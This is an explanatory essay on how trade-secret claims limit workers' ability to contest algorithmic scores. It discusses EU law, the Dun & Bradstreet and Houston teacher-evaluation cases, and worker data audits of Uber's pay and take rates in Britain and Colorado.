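Information must meet three conditions to count as a trade secret under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies do not register trade secrets the way they register patents, so nobody examines a company's claim to one until someone disputes it.

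Some parts of Marta's shift score are more likely than others to qualify as trade secrets under this test. The source code probably qualifies if the company restricts access to it. So do the fitted weights of a learned model, since a rival could copy them and avoid years of collecting delivery records. A threshold is less likely to qualify. It may no longer be secret if couriers have worked out that the best shifts go to anyone above 85 and discuss this in their chat groups, and it would be of little use to a competitor with a different score. The fact that punctuality counts is hardly a secret. A company that labels its whole system confidential is therefore probably claiming more than the law protects.

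### Why companies want secrecy

Competition is a serious concern because many couriers work for two apps. If a platform sent its exact weights to several thousand of them, its rivals would probably have the weights within days, and the platform would struggle to find out who had shared them.

Workers could also exploit what they learn. A warehouse picker who knew that the software counted items but ignored their weight could raise her score by leaving the heavy boxes to her colleagues. This argument for refusal is strongest for fraud checks, which a dishonest worker can evade once she knows what triggers them. It is weaker for a measure like punctuality, because a courier who responds by arriving on time is doing what the company wants.

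Some employers cannot explain a score because they bought the software and never received the details. The supplier may provide only results and a user manual, and the contract may forbid the employer to share even those. This is a real difficulty, but the employer agreed to the contract. In *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), the law firm CMS advises companies that buy automated decision-making to reassess their contracts so that the people affected get proper information. For platforms, a recital of the European Union's Platform Work Directive states that the duties apply even if an outside provider runs the system.

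### How EU law limits the claim

The Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions for workers. Under Article 3, workers and their representatives acquire a trade secret lawfully if they obtain it by exercising their rights to information and consultation. A Spanish works council that receives the parameters of a scheduling system this way has therefore not misappropriated them. Under Article 5, a court must dismiss a company's claim against a worker for passing a secret to her representatives if they needed the information to do their job and were acting within the law.

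These articles protect people who already have the information or a right to it. They neither oblige an employer to disclose anything nor allow a union to publish what it receives. Under Directive 2002/14, the general law on information and consultation, governments must forbid workers' representatives and their experts from revealing what an employer has legitimately told them in confidence. In specific cases, an employer may withhold information if disclosure would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business. Representatives can ask a court or an authority to review such a refusal.

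The GDPR governs individual requests for data. Under its recital 63, the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". A company may therefore withhold some of the information requested, but not all of it. Under a recital of the Trade Secrets Directive, that directive should not affect people's right of access to their personal data.

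### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Austrian customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract first complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency to explain its logic. The agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more than it already had. Austria's data protection act supported this argument because it generally ruled out access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The court still found against the agency in 2019, holding that it had failed to explain the score or, at the very least, had not given sufficient reasons for being unable to.

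The dispute over enforcing that decision reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which reasoned that a person needs an explanation so that she can state her view and contest a decision made about her. The explanation must therefore let her understand which of her personal data the company used. A company is not excused from this duty because its model is complex.

A formula alone does not meet the standard. If Marta's platform sent her an equation with 40 coefficients, it would have disclosed almost everything, but she still would not know whether she lost the Friday shifts because of late deliveries or refused jobs. The standard also suits companies, because they can usually give a good explanation without disclosing the equation.

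But a plain explanation is hard to verify, and the Court of Justice did not give the customer an automatic right to the formula and comparison scores that the Vienna court's expert had recommended disclosing. She can check her own data for errors but may need an authority or a court to establish whether the explanation matches the software.

The judges did address the contradiction in her file between a very good score and a refusal. If the agency had produced a different profile for the phone company, she was entitled to see it and to learn why the two results differed.

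The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exclusion was incompatible with this procedure because a member state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

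The company therefore no longer makes the final decision on what is secret. CMS notes that the judgment leaves open how much information a company must hand over and how it will be protected, although the GDPR does bind the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy. CMS thinks this uncertainty may deter companies from relying on trade secrets, since a company that gives an adequate explanation at the outset is less likely to have to show its model to a regulator. This incentive to explain early could matter more to workers than the procedure.

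### A courier asks why her score fell

Suppose Marta's score drops from 88 to 71 and she loses first pick of the Friday shifts. When she asks why, the platform replies that a supplier calculates the score and that the method is a trade secret. Under the judgment, the dispute would go as follows.

1. Marta asks for a copy of her data and for the logic behind the score. The copy should include the score itself and the ratings and delivery times that went into it. She has a right to this data even if a human made the decision.
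2. She also has a right to the logic if the decision was solely automated and affected her significantly. The supplier's involvement does not necessarily prevent this. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be the automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains. An app that opens the shift calendar by score alone should meet this test. If a dispatcher considers the score along with other information, the platform has a better defence.
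3. The platform has to look for an explanation that does not reveal the secret. For example, it could tell her that nine late deliveries in four weeks account for most of the drop, and that with no more than four she would have kept her place. A competitor could do little with that.
4. If the platform still refuses, Marta complains to the data protection authority or goes to court. The platform must then submit the information it wants to protect. It may have to get this from the supplier first.
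5. The authority or court decides whether the information is a trade secret at all. If it is, the next question is how much of it Marta needs to contest the score. She might receive the threshold for late deliveries but not the weights.
6. Marta contests the score. She might show that five of the nine deliveries were late because a restaurant's kitchen was slow.

Few couriers would get past the third step without help, because a complaint can take years and the shifts are lost within a week. The judgment also does not require the platform to restore the courier's score while the authority considers the complaint.

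### Confidential evidence under the Platform Work Directive

Article 21 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive lets a court or authority handling a dispute about the directive order the platform to disclose any relevant evidence "which lies in its control". National courts must also be able to order the platform to disclose confidential information they consider relevant, and to protect that information effectively when they do.

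This is broader than the GDPR procedure in that it covers evidence about anything in the directive. A court could demand the records behind a decision that a human made with the software's support, or order the platform to produce internal rules in a dispute over whether a courier is an employee. Article 19 lets representatives take part in such proceedings on workers' behalf, so Marta would not have to argue about statistical models by herself.

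Article 21 does not settle who may read the evidence, so national procedure will decide, and it may differ a good deal between countries. A court could let the courier and her lawyer see the evidence on condition that they keep it secret, or show them only a redacted version.

If the supplier holds the code, a platform might also rely on the words "in its control" to argue that it cannot produce what it has never had. Since the platform's duties apply whoever runs the system, a judge could reasonably expect the platform to obtain the information or accept the consequences of having no evidence. But Article 21 does not expressly let a court issue an order against the supplier. It also does not cover a warehouse picker, whose employer is not a platform.

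### The aptitude tests at Detroit Edison

American courts dealt with a similar conflict long before algorithmic management. In 1971 Detroit Edison, an electricity company, advertised six openings for instrument technicians at its plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten employees from the plant's bargaining unit applied, but all of them scored below the pass mark on an aptitude test, and the company gave the jobs to people from outside the unit. The collective agreement favoured seniority unless candidates' abilities differed significantly, so the union filed a grievance and asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and the scores.

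The company had already given the union two studies of how well the test predicted performance and, during the arbitration, anonymous scores and details of how it calculated them. It also provided about 146 sample questions, according to its lawyer in a transcript published by the U.S. Supreme Court. The company refused to hand over the real questions, because applicants who had seen them could prepare and the test would no longer measure aptitude. It offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice, and to release the score of any employee who consented. The union rejected both offers. It objected to hiring an outsider for what it regarded as ordinary grievance work.

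The National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, on condition that the union did not copy the tests or show them to employees who might take them. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Board had gone too far on the tests. They doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking the conditions, and they particularly feared accidental leaks. Six justices also held that the company could insist on the employees' consent before it released scores with names. The case then returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which refused in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* (1979) to enforce either part of the order.

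In his dissent, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Byron White identified the weaknesses of the psychologist compromise. The union would have to pay for an expert it might not need, and the expense could discourage it from asking for the tests at all. The psychologist would also become a partner in a process that Congress had entrusted to the union. White added that if some employees withheld consent to release their scores, the union might be unable to detect a pattern of bias. A union that wanted to compare pickers' rankings by age or sex would face the same problem.

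The studies and the scores were enough for the union to challenge the pass mark without the test questions. The arbitrator considered the test a reliable predictor but thought the pass mark of 10.3 too high. He ordered the company to reconsider the three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and it promoted one of them.

An employer today could cite the ruling to withhold the weights behind a productivity score, but the comparison is imperfect because an aptitude question is useless once the applicant knows the answer, while walking speed can still be measured after pickers learn that it counts. Under the ruling, a union is not entitled to everything in the form it wants just because it claims a need. The result depends on the circumstances, so an employer that wants secrecy should have to show what disclosure would damage.

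### Houston's secret teacher scores

In Houston, Texas, the employer itself could not see how the software worked. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District, which runs the city's public schools, rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. Its "value-added" score estimated how much a teacher had contributed to her pupils' progress. Broadly, the program compared the average growth in her pupils' test results with the average for the same grade or course across Texas. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands by the result. A meaningless difference, such as that between –1.99 and –2.01, could move a teacher from "below" to "well below".

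From 2012 to 2014, test results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3% in the 2011–12 school year to 25% in 2013–14. The Houston Federation of Teachers and a group of individual teachers sued in 2014.

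The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* in May 2017. SAS had refused to reveal its algorithms to the district or the teachers, and the district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district also would not correct mistakes promptly. It told teachers that changing one person's data would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

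The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, and a teacher's contract can give her a property interest in her job. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeal court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the men could not have them retested. Smith reasoned that teachers likewise needed a chance to check the accuracy of their scores. The district replied that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, writing that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

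The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. One of their own experts had conceded that EVAAS scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures. The judge therefore protected the teachers' ability to check that their scores were calculated correctly, but still allowed the district to choose a poor measure of teaching.

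The ruling has limited reach. It only allowed the due-process claim to continue towards a trial, and the parties settled before one took place. It also depends on the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds public employers but not private companies, so a private warehouse could dismiss a picker based on a secret score without violating the amendment.

### After the settlement

In the October 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over their value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the American Federation of Teachers. The district also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president, Zeph Capo, said the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores for dismissals, because no contractor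 was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

But the district had already stopped using EVAAS. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it by the time of the settlement. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, but the ruling came too late to have caused it. The settlement created a barrier to bringing secret scores back as a ground for dismissal. Value-added models remained lawful elsewhere in Texas. In *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*, a letter about a separate settlement, the Texas Education Agency told districts that they could still use them.

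Houston now rates teachers by rules that anyone can read. A state-appointed board approved the current system 8 to 0 despite union objections, according to Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan*. The manual for 2025–26, Houston Independent School District's *TES At-a-Glance* (2025), gives 45 points for classroom observations, 35 for pupils' results, 15 for planning and professionalism, and 5 for the school's performance. It also includes the tables for converting results into points. For instance, a maths teacher of younger pupils can earn up to 10 points, depending on how many pupils make enough progress by mid-year.

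She still cannot fully check her rating, because those points depend on her percentile among comparable teachers and she would need her colleagues' results. The district then ranks teachers again on their total points, aiming to put 3% in the lowest category and 40% in the middle one. Judge Smith had criticised EVAAS because one teacher's wrong score could alter all the others. A ranking has a milder form of this weakness, since an error in one teacher's data can push a colleague across a category boundary.

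The stakes have also risen, because from 2026–27 returning teachers earn between $70,000 and $101,000 depending on their rating, according to Houston Independent School District's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. That page gives pupils' results a weight of 30%, not 35%, and its weights add up to only 95%. The mistake is easy to spot because the district published the rules. But publishing them has not settled the argument about fairness. Michelle Williams, president of another teachers' union, told the board that the new system penalises teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils still learning English. The plaintiffs made much the same complaint about EVAAS in 2014.

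### Who can check the company's account

A judge or data protection authority who sees the secret can compare the company's explanation with the software. Few judges could do this unaided, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to decide what the agency should disclose. Marta may also be unable to correct errors in evidence she cannot see. Only she knows, for example, that the restaurant was slow. Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive reduces this problem in lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets. If a court restricts access to documents, at least one person from each side and their lawyers must still be able to see them. The article does not cover ordinary requests for data, but a court could adopt the same arrangement for them.

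An expert under a duty of secrecy can check the account on the workers' behalf. This works best if the union chooses the expert and the employer pays, which would answer White's objection about cost. German works councils already have a similar arrangement, in which their experts must keep business secrets and the employer pays for them. But the expert needs enough material. In Houston, greater access to the code was not enough to reproduce a teacher's score, because the score also depended on other teachers' data. The union also has to trust a conclusion whose basis the expert cannot fully reveal.

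If the company discloses the logic without the code, the worker gets a usable explanation, but only the company knows whether it is true. She can catch an obvious contradiction, as the Austrian customer did, but would probably miss a subtler falsehood, such as a claim that punctuality counts most when in fact acceptance rate does. To detect that, she would need other couriers' records or one of the other two arrangements.

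The three can work together. Marta could receive a plain explanation, her union's expert could test it against the model, and a judge could decide what to do if the two did not match. The Platform Work Directive provides some of this, but its right to a paid expert does not cover a dispute over one courier's score.

Under the Houston remedy, nobody needs to check a secret calculation, because the employer may not dismiss anyone on the basis of it. The supplier keeps its code secret, and the employer has to choose between a system that workers can verify and one that it cannot use to dismiss them. This is the only one of these solutions that places the burden of secrecy on the employer.

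## Audits built from workers' own data

Even when a company keeps its software secret, every job it assigns and every payment it makes leaves a record. Workers who pool these records can study the software without seeing the code or trusting the company's account of it. Researchers call this an external audit.

### From screenshots to access requests

Early audits relied on what workers could see on their phones. In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, replaced a simple pay formula with one that it did not explain. The researcher Dana Calacci built the Shipt Calculator with groups of Shipt workers, who could text in screenshots of their pay. Software read the figures and added them to a shared pool. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the Oxford study of Uber's pay, the new formula had uneven effects, so two colleagues could accurately report opposite changes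 in their pay.

Screenshots are laborious to collect and capture only what the app displays. Platforms also dismiss them as cherry-picked, according to *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025). Larger sets of records are harder to dismiss. The group Rideshare Drivers United gathered records of 12,000 rides from 55 drivers in California and calculated that the drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. That was far less than the companies had promised in the campaign for Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that kept drivers self-employed.

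Drivers in Britain and the EU can instead make access requests under the GDPR. The files come from the company's own systems, so drivers cannot select only their worst trips, and the files include data that the app never displays. The Oxford researchers knew of only one earlier large algorithm audit based on such requests, a German project on credit scores.

### Forty files per driver

Uber used to pay drivers in Britain by a rule they could check. A fare depended on distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed 20% of it, later 25%. In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it covered the whole country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share of the fare, called the take rate, can differ on every trip. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they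 had paid.

Reuben Binns and Jake Stein, who led the Oxford study, worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit behind the Amsterdam cases. Drivers authorised the non-profit to request their data on their behalf. The audit used the files of 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Fifteen drivers helped choose the questions. Many doubted that Uber still kept only 25% of fares, and one said he had earned £32 from a trip for which the passenger paid £64. Others complained of longer waits between jobs. The researchers therefore measured hourly pay, take rates, waiting time and how predictable pay was.

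Uber's reply to each request typically contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. Uber supplied a guide to the data, but the researchers also compared columns with weekly pay statements and asked drivers what the entries meant. They removed names and email addresses before analysing the pooled records. After consulting legal experts, they concluded that Uber was unlikely to sue them over trade secrets.

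The researchers matched passengers' fares to drivers' pay by time, because the files had no trip identifier linking the two. For example, one table might record a £20 fare for a trip that ended at 18:42, and another a £14.20 payment to the driver a minute later. If both belong to the same trip, Uber kept £5.80, or 29%. The method worked for ordinary trip payments but not for tolls and similar charges, which the researchers could not reliably match to a particular trip.

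The study has no take rates for the year from February 2022 to February 2023. In February 2022 the column called "original fare" stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and Uber's commission charges disappeared from the payments table. This coincided with Uber's changes to comply in part with the UK Supreme Court's ruling on drivers' status. The fare column became usable again in February 2023, just as dynamic pricing began. The study therefore compares take rates from before and after the gap, and cannot show whether Uber's share had already started to change during it.

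### Hourly pay and waiting time

A driver's hourly pay depends on whether waiting counts as work. Uber pays drivers for the time they spend driving to and carrying passengers. The employment tribunal also counted the time they spend logged in and available, a view the Supreme Court upheld. From 2020 to 2024, the drivers in the study averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs.

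Adjusted for inflation, drivers' hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14%, when waiting time is counted. Without waiting time, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Dividing one measure by the other suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% afterwards. By this calculation, longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay.

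The headline figure may therefore overstate the damage done by the new pricing formula. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers, and more cars competing for the same passengers would lengthen waits under any formula. But Uber controls how many drivers it admits, and their waits cost it almost nothing because it doesn't pay for that time. Dynamic pricing could also have lengthened waits if higher fares put passengers off.

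Average hourly earnings can also change because different people are driving. To avoid this, the researchers selected the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the £3.14 fall across all drivers, although it is only £1.45. They could still be right if the figures for the 114 drivers, unlike those for all drivers, are not adjusted for inflation, but they do not say so.

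Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had stayed, and this raised the overall average. The British data do not show that Uber favours new drivers, though the pattern resembles the complaint from India that newcomers do better. Among the 114 drivers, neither years of experience nor hours worked made a clear difference to who gained and who lost.

The drivers who gained did tend to accept a slightly larger share of the trips Uber offered them. This might mean that Uber rewards drivers who accept more trips, as some drivers suspected. It might equally mean that drivers with better offers had less reason to refuse.

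### How a 25% average can hide a loss

Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25% after dynamic pricing began, but its median share rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Only 46% of drivers still averaged at least 75% of the fare.

The table shows how the mean can hide a loss. In this invented example, passengers pay £100 in total for a driver's five trips. Under the old system, Uber would have kept £25.

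| Trip | Uber's take rate | Uber keeps, if every fare is £20 | Uber keeps, if fares differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | £7.00 | £10.50 of £30 |
| B | 32% | £6.40 | £6.40 of £20 |
| C | 29% | £5.80 | £5.80 of £20 |
| D | 29% | £5.80 | £5.80 of £20 |
| E | 0% | £0 | £0 of £10 |
| All five | Mean 25%, median 29% | £25.00 of £100 | £28.50 of £100 |

If every fare is £20, Uber takes more than the old commission on four of the five trips, but trip E makes up the difference and the driver still takes home £75. If Uber takes its highest rate from the most expensive trip and its lowest from the cheapest, the mean of the five rates is still 25%, but he takes home only £71.50.

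The researchers think something like this happened. They calculated Uber's surplus, what remains of the fares after paying the driver, for each hour a driver spent carrying a passenger or on the way to one. The surplus rose 38%, from £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber's other costs come out of this surplus, so it is not profit.

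The paper does not mention adjusting the surplus for inflation. British prices rose by 20–25% between the two periods, depending on the index. If £8.47 and £11.70 are cash amounts, the real increase was only about 10–15%. Uber would still have gained while drivers' real pay was falling, but by much less.

Another finding, that Uber takes a bigger cut of more valuable trips, attracted more attention. Binns described it in the University of Oxford's news release *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025). The study also reports that drivers earn less per minute on those trips, but the evidence for this is weak because the chart behind it sorts trips by Uber's take rate, not by fare.

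In an imaginary set of trips, fares are either £1.00 or £1.20 a minute and pay is either 60p or 80p, with no connection between the two. Uber's cut ranges from 20% on trips with the low fare and high pay to 50% on trips with the high fare and low pay. The chart would seem to show that pay falls as fares rise, although drivers earn an average of 70p a minute at either fare. Sorting the trips by fare instead of by Uber's cut would be a fairer test. Uber would still take a larger cut of the expensive trips in this example, so that finding doesn't depend on how the trips are sorted.

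The researchers also tested whether drivers' experience still helped them predict what a trip would pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and then used them to predict pay in another year. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but the one trained on 2022 trips scored –54 for 2023. The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' old knowledge much less useful.

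The study's own results give reason for doubt. A model trained only on trips from 2019, long before dynamic pricing, scored 0.83 for 2024, and one trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023. Models trained on old data therefore seem to have kept much of their accuracy in some comparisons. A score as bad as –54 might even come from a change in the data, since the meaning of at least one column had changed in the 2022 files. The study is more convincing on pay and take rates, where readers can follow the arithmetic from the records to the result.

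### Uber's response and its weekly figure

Uber said it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It added that the share it keeps, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years. The study's unchanged mean of 25% is largely consistent with this. Uber also pointed out that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. That helps drivers choose between offers, but it does not show them how Uber divides the fare.

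Uber said that its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers are working more hours. Uber could settle whether hourly pay has fallen by publishing average pay per logged-in hour.

Campaigners also went beyond the evidence. Worker Info Exchange estimated that British drivers had lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025, on the basis that Uber's commission had risen worldwide from 20% to 30%. The audit it helped produce found no such rise in Uber's average commission in Britain.

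Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show British drivers how much it kept from their trips each week. The study came out some months later, so its publication cannot have caused the change, which Uber credits to feedback from drivers and the GMB union. Uber calculates the amount it keeps by subtracting promotions, third-party fees such as tolls, and the driver's earnings, including tips and holiday pay, from passengers' fares.

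Discounts explain part of the difference between Uber's figure and the researchers'. If Uber offers a passenger £4 off a £20 fare and pays the driver £13, the weekly statement records that Uber kept £3. The Oxford method puts Uber's cut at £7, because it treats the full £20 as the value of the trip and the discount as Uber's own choice. Uber's calculation is better for measuring the money it has left, and the Oxford method for measuring the driver's share of the list price.

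A weekly total also hides the variation between trips. Andrew Brem, Uber's general manager in the UK, accepts that the company now keeps more of some fares than it used to and much less of others. In TaxiPoint's *Uber’s UK General Manager addresses driver concerns over earnings transparency*, he says that this flexibility produces more trips overall and that a single trip is a poor guide to Uber's share over time. He is right about single trips, but drivers who see only weekly totals cannot find out on which kinds of trip Uber keeps the most.

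Since the audit, Uber has disclosed in new driver terms that its fee for each ride is between 3% and 49%, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%* (2025). This confirms that the wide variation in the audit was real. The article adds, without giving data, that Uber often keeps a smaller share of longer or more valuable trips, which is the opposite of the Oxford finding. DM News' *Uber Now Lets Drivers See What the Passenger Paid*, an article on a small driver-news site, reports that British drivers can also look up individual passengers' fares through the app's privacy menu. If so, drivers could now check their own trips by hand, though they would have to open them one at a time.

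### FairFare in Colorado

American drivers have no general right like the one in Article 15, so researchers there needed another way to get complete records. FairFare began after a Colorado union failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some of the union's organisers thought lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could quote internal data. The union wanted its own figures before it tried again in 2024.

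Its members first suggested investigating bonuses and special offers, but an offer disappears after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrives while the driver is on the road. They settled on take rates instead. The researchers proposed putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could report their fares. Drivers rejected the idea because a passenger who disliked it might complain to Uber, which could then close the driver's account.

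The team turned to Argyle, a company that retrieves pay records from workers' online accounts with their permission. A driver links his Uber account to FairFare through Argyle, which then supplies records of his past trips and adds new ones daily. The records include what each passenger paid. A researcher checked them by booking rides with a colleague who drove for Uber, and the amounts matched what both saw in the app. The team had to leave out Lyft, Uber's main American rival, because Lyft's records in Argyle did not include passengers' fares.

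The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, WhatsApp groups and visits to the airport. Their records covered 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. On average a passenger paid $24.71, and the driver received $13.60 plus a tip of $2.82. Uber's average take rate was 30%. The researchers excluded rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average. The Oxford study kept such rides, so its 25% figure is not directly comparable.

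Uber's share in Colorado peaked at about 44% around 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024, while its median share in Britain rose. Both places had moved to algorithmic pricing, so the pricing method does not by itself determine how much Uber keeps. The Colorado researchers could not compare the periods before and after the change more closely because they did not know exactly when Uber had introduced algorithmic pricing there.

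Calacci and colleagues also report that Uber took a larger share of fares at busy times, when it raises prices. The most common take rate was 39% on those rides and 27% on others, but the average on busy-time rides was 31%, close to the 30% average for all rides. Airport trips also had a slightly higher most common rate than other trips, but their average of 29% was slightly below the overall average. These figures therefore don't show that a typical driver loses much more of the fare whenever demand rises.

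Before showing drivers their own results, FairFare asked them to guess Uber's average share. They guessed 55% and thought 21% would be fair. The actual figure was 33%, so Uber kept more than drivers considered fair but much less than they believed.

This was awkward for a campaign. The researchers acknowledge that averages hid the extreme cases that persuade the public, and that organisers looked for other data when the results did not support their members' accounts. Individual rides on which Uber kept 80% or more were more useful to the organisers. Those rides were real, but someone who heard only about them would get a false idea of normal pay.

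Colorado passed its transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75, in 2024. Two union officials told the researchers that FairFare had given them "a clearer picture of what to debate", strengthened their case for disclosure, and made them feel better prepared to negotiate with the companies. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers make the stronger claim that the data directly influenced the law's wording, but in the discussion section they admit that they cannot trace any phrase in the law to the data.

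The evidence better supports the more cautious version. Only two people gave interviews, both from the organisation that had helped design the tool, and one of the researchers worked there part-time. The researchers suspected that the two officials were reluctant to criticise them. FairFare probably helped the union argue its case, but nobody can say whether the bill would have failed without it. The project kept growing, and by late November 2024 more than 500 drivers across the United States had contributed data on over 800,000 rides.

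### An audit of three drivers in 2026

In June 2026 Len Sherman of Columbia Business School published an audit of Uber drivers' pay. It covered only three drivers, but they had about a decade of records and 50,000 trips between them. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, reports that the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar passengers paid in Uber's early years. Their share fell to about 60 cents after Uber cut pay in 2019. By 2026, according to the article, Uber was taking more than half in many American cities.

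The drivers' records are good evidence of how their own share changed, but the drivers worked in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, so the records are poor evidence about the rest of the country. Uber disputes the result. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber said it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025.

Much of the gap may come from insurance, which Uber deducts before it calculates its share. Suppose a passenger pays $40, the driver gets $19, and Uber attributes $13 to insurance and other outside costs. The driver sees that $21, or 52.5%, went elsewhere, while Uber can say it kept $8, or 20%. Which figure is fairer depends largely on whether the $13 is a real cost of that trip.

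Sherman tested this on 100 nearly identical trips that one driver made in the same car on the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating expenses that Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. The fare and the driver's pay explained the differences, with reported expenses higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. The day, the time and the type of service did not explain them.

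Sellers concludes that the algorithm is pricing workers rather than risk, but 100 trips by one man are too little evidence for that. The pattern still needs an explanation, since the cost of insuring a trip should not rise because the driver was paid less for it. Anyone comparing take rates should therefore ask to see the insurance costs too.

### Rules, causes and missing workers

Pooled records show outcomes and sometimes information that a company holds but does not display, such as the fares Uber had removed from drivers' reports.

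The rule that produced the outcomes is much harder to recover. Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company was working on matching trips and prices to individual drivers, based on their preferences and behaviour. The Oxford records could be consistent either with this or with a formula that ignores the driver's identity and responds only to place, time and demand. Researchers can rarely tell which is true from past trips, because two drivers almost never complete the same trip at the same moment.

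In a 2026 video for the news outlet More Perfect Union, Gardner and Quigley describe a test with seven drivers that found different pay for the same rides. The magazine Consumer Reports found in another test that 174 passengers received different prices for the same trip. Uber said both findings were wrong. Tests like these could show that the software treats people differently, but not which of a person's characteristics it used.

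The Oxford researchers state that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, waiting time or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed during the same period, and drivers may have worked differently in response to the new system. Only the variation in take rates follows directly from dynamic pricing, because the old system applied one fixed rate.

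A staggered launch would have helped researchers separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other causes of lower pay. If Uber had introduced it in Leeds three months after London, for instance, they could have checked whether pay fell in London first. A national rise in driver numbers or a general fall in demand would probably have affected both cities at about the same time. But Uber never published when each region switched.

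The workers who take part may also differ from the rest. The 258 British drivers came from a workforce of about 100,000, and all had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices. They resembled other drivers in sex and were somewhat younger, but their pay may still have been different. The group of 114 includes only people who kept driving for two years. It leaves out anyone who quit because pay had become too low, so the study may understate the harm to existing drivers. Drivers with a grievance may also have been keener to join, which would lead the study to overstate the harm.

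### How much depends on the company

These audits need a company's records, though not its consent. The Oxford researchers warn that getting complete replies often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Calacci and colleagues say that platforms' failure to comply had hampered Worker Info Exchange's earlier efforts to pool data. A researcher working alone could not easily repeat the study. Even the Amsterdam collective claim over Uber's pay, reported in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026), depends on an organisation that had spent years collecting drivers' files.

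A company can also disrupt an audit without refusing a request for data. Uber answered requests that covered 2022, but the change to one column still left the researchers without a year of take rates. There is no evidence that Uber made the change to disrupt the audit. FairFare has a different weakness, because it relies on Argyle and on Uber continuing to show fares in drivers' accounts. Lyft's records already omit fares, and if Uber removed them too, the tool could no longer calculate take rates.

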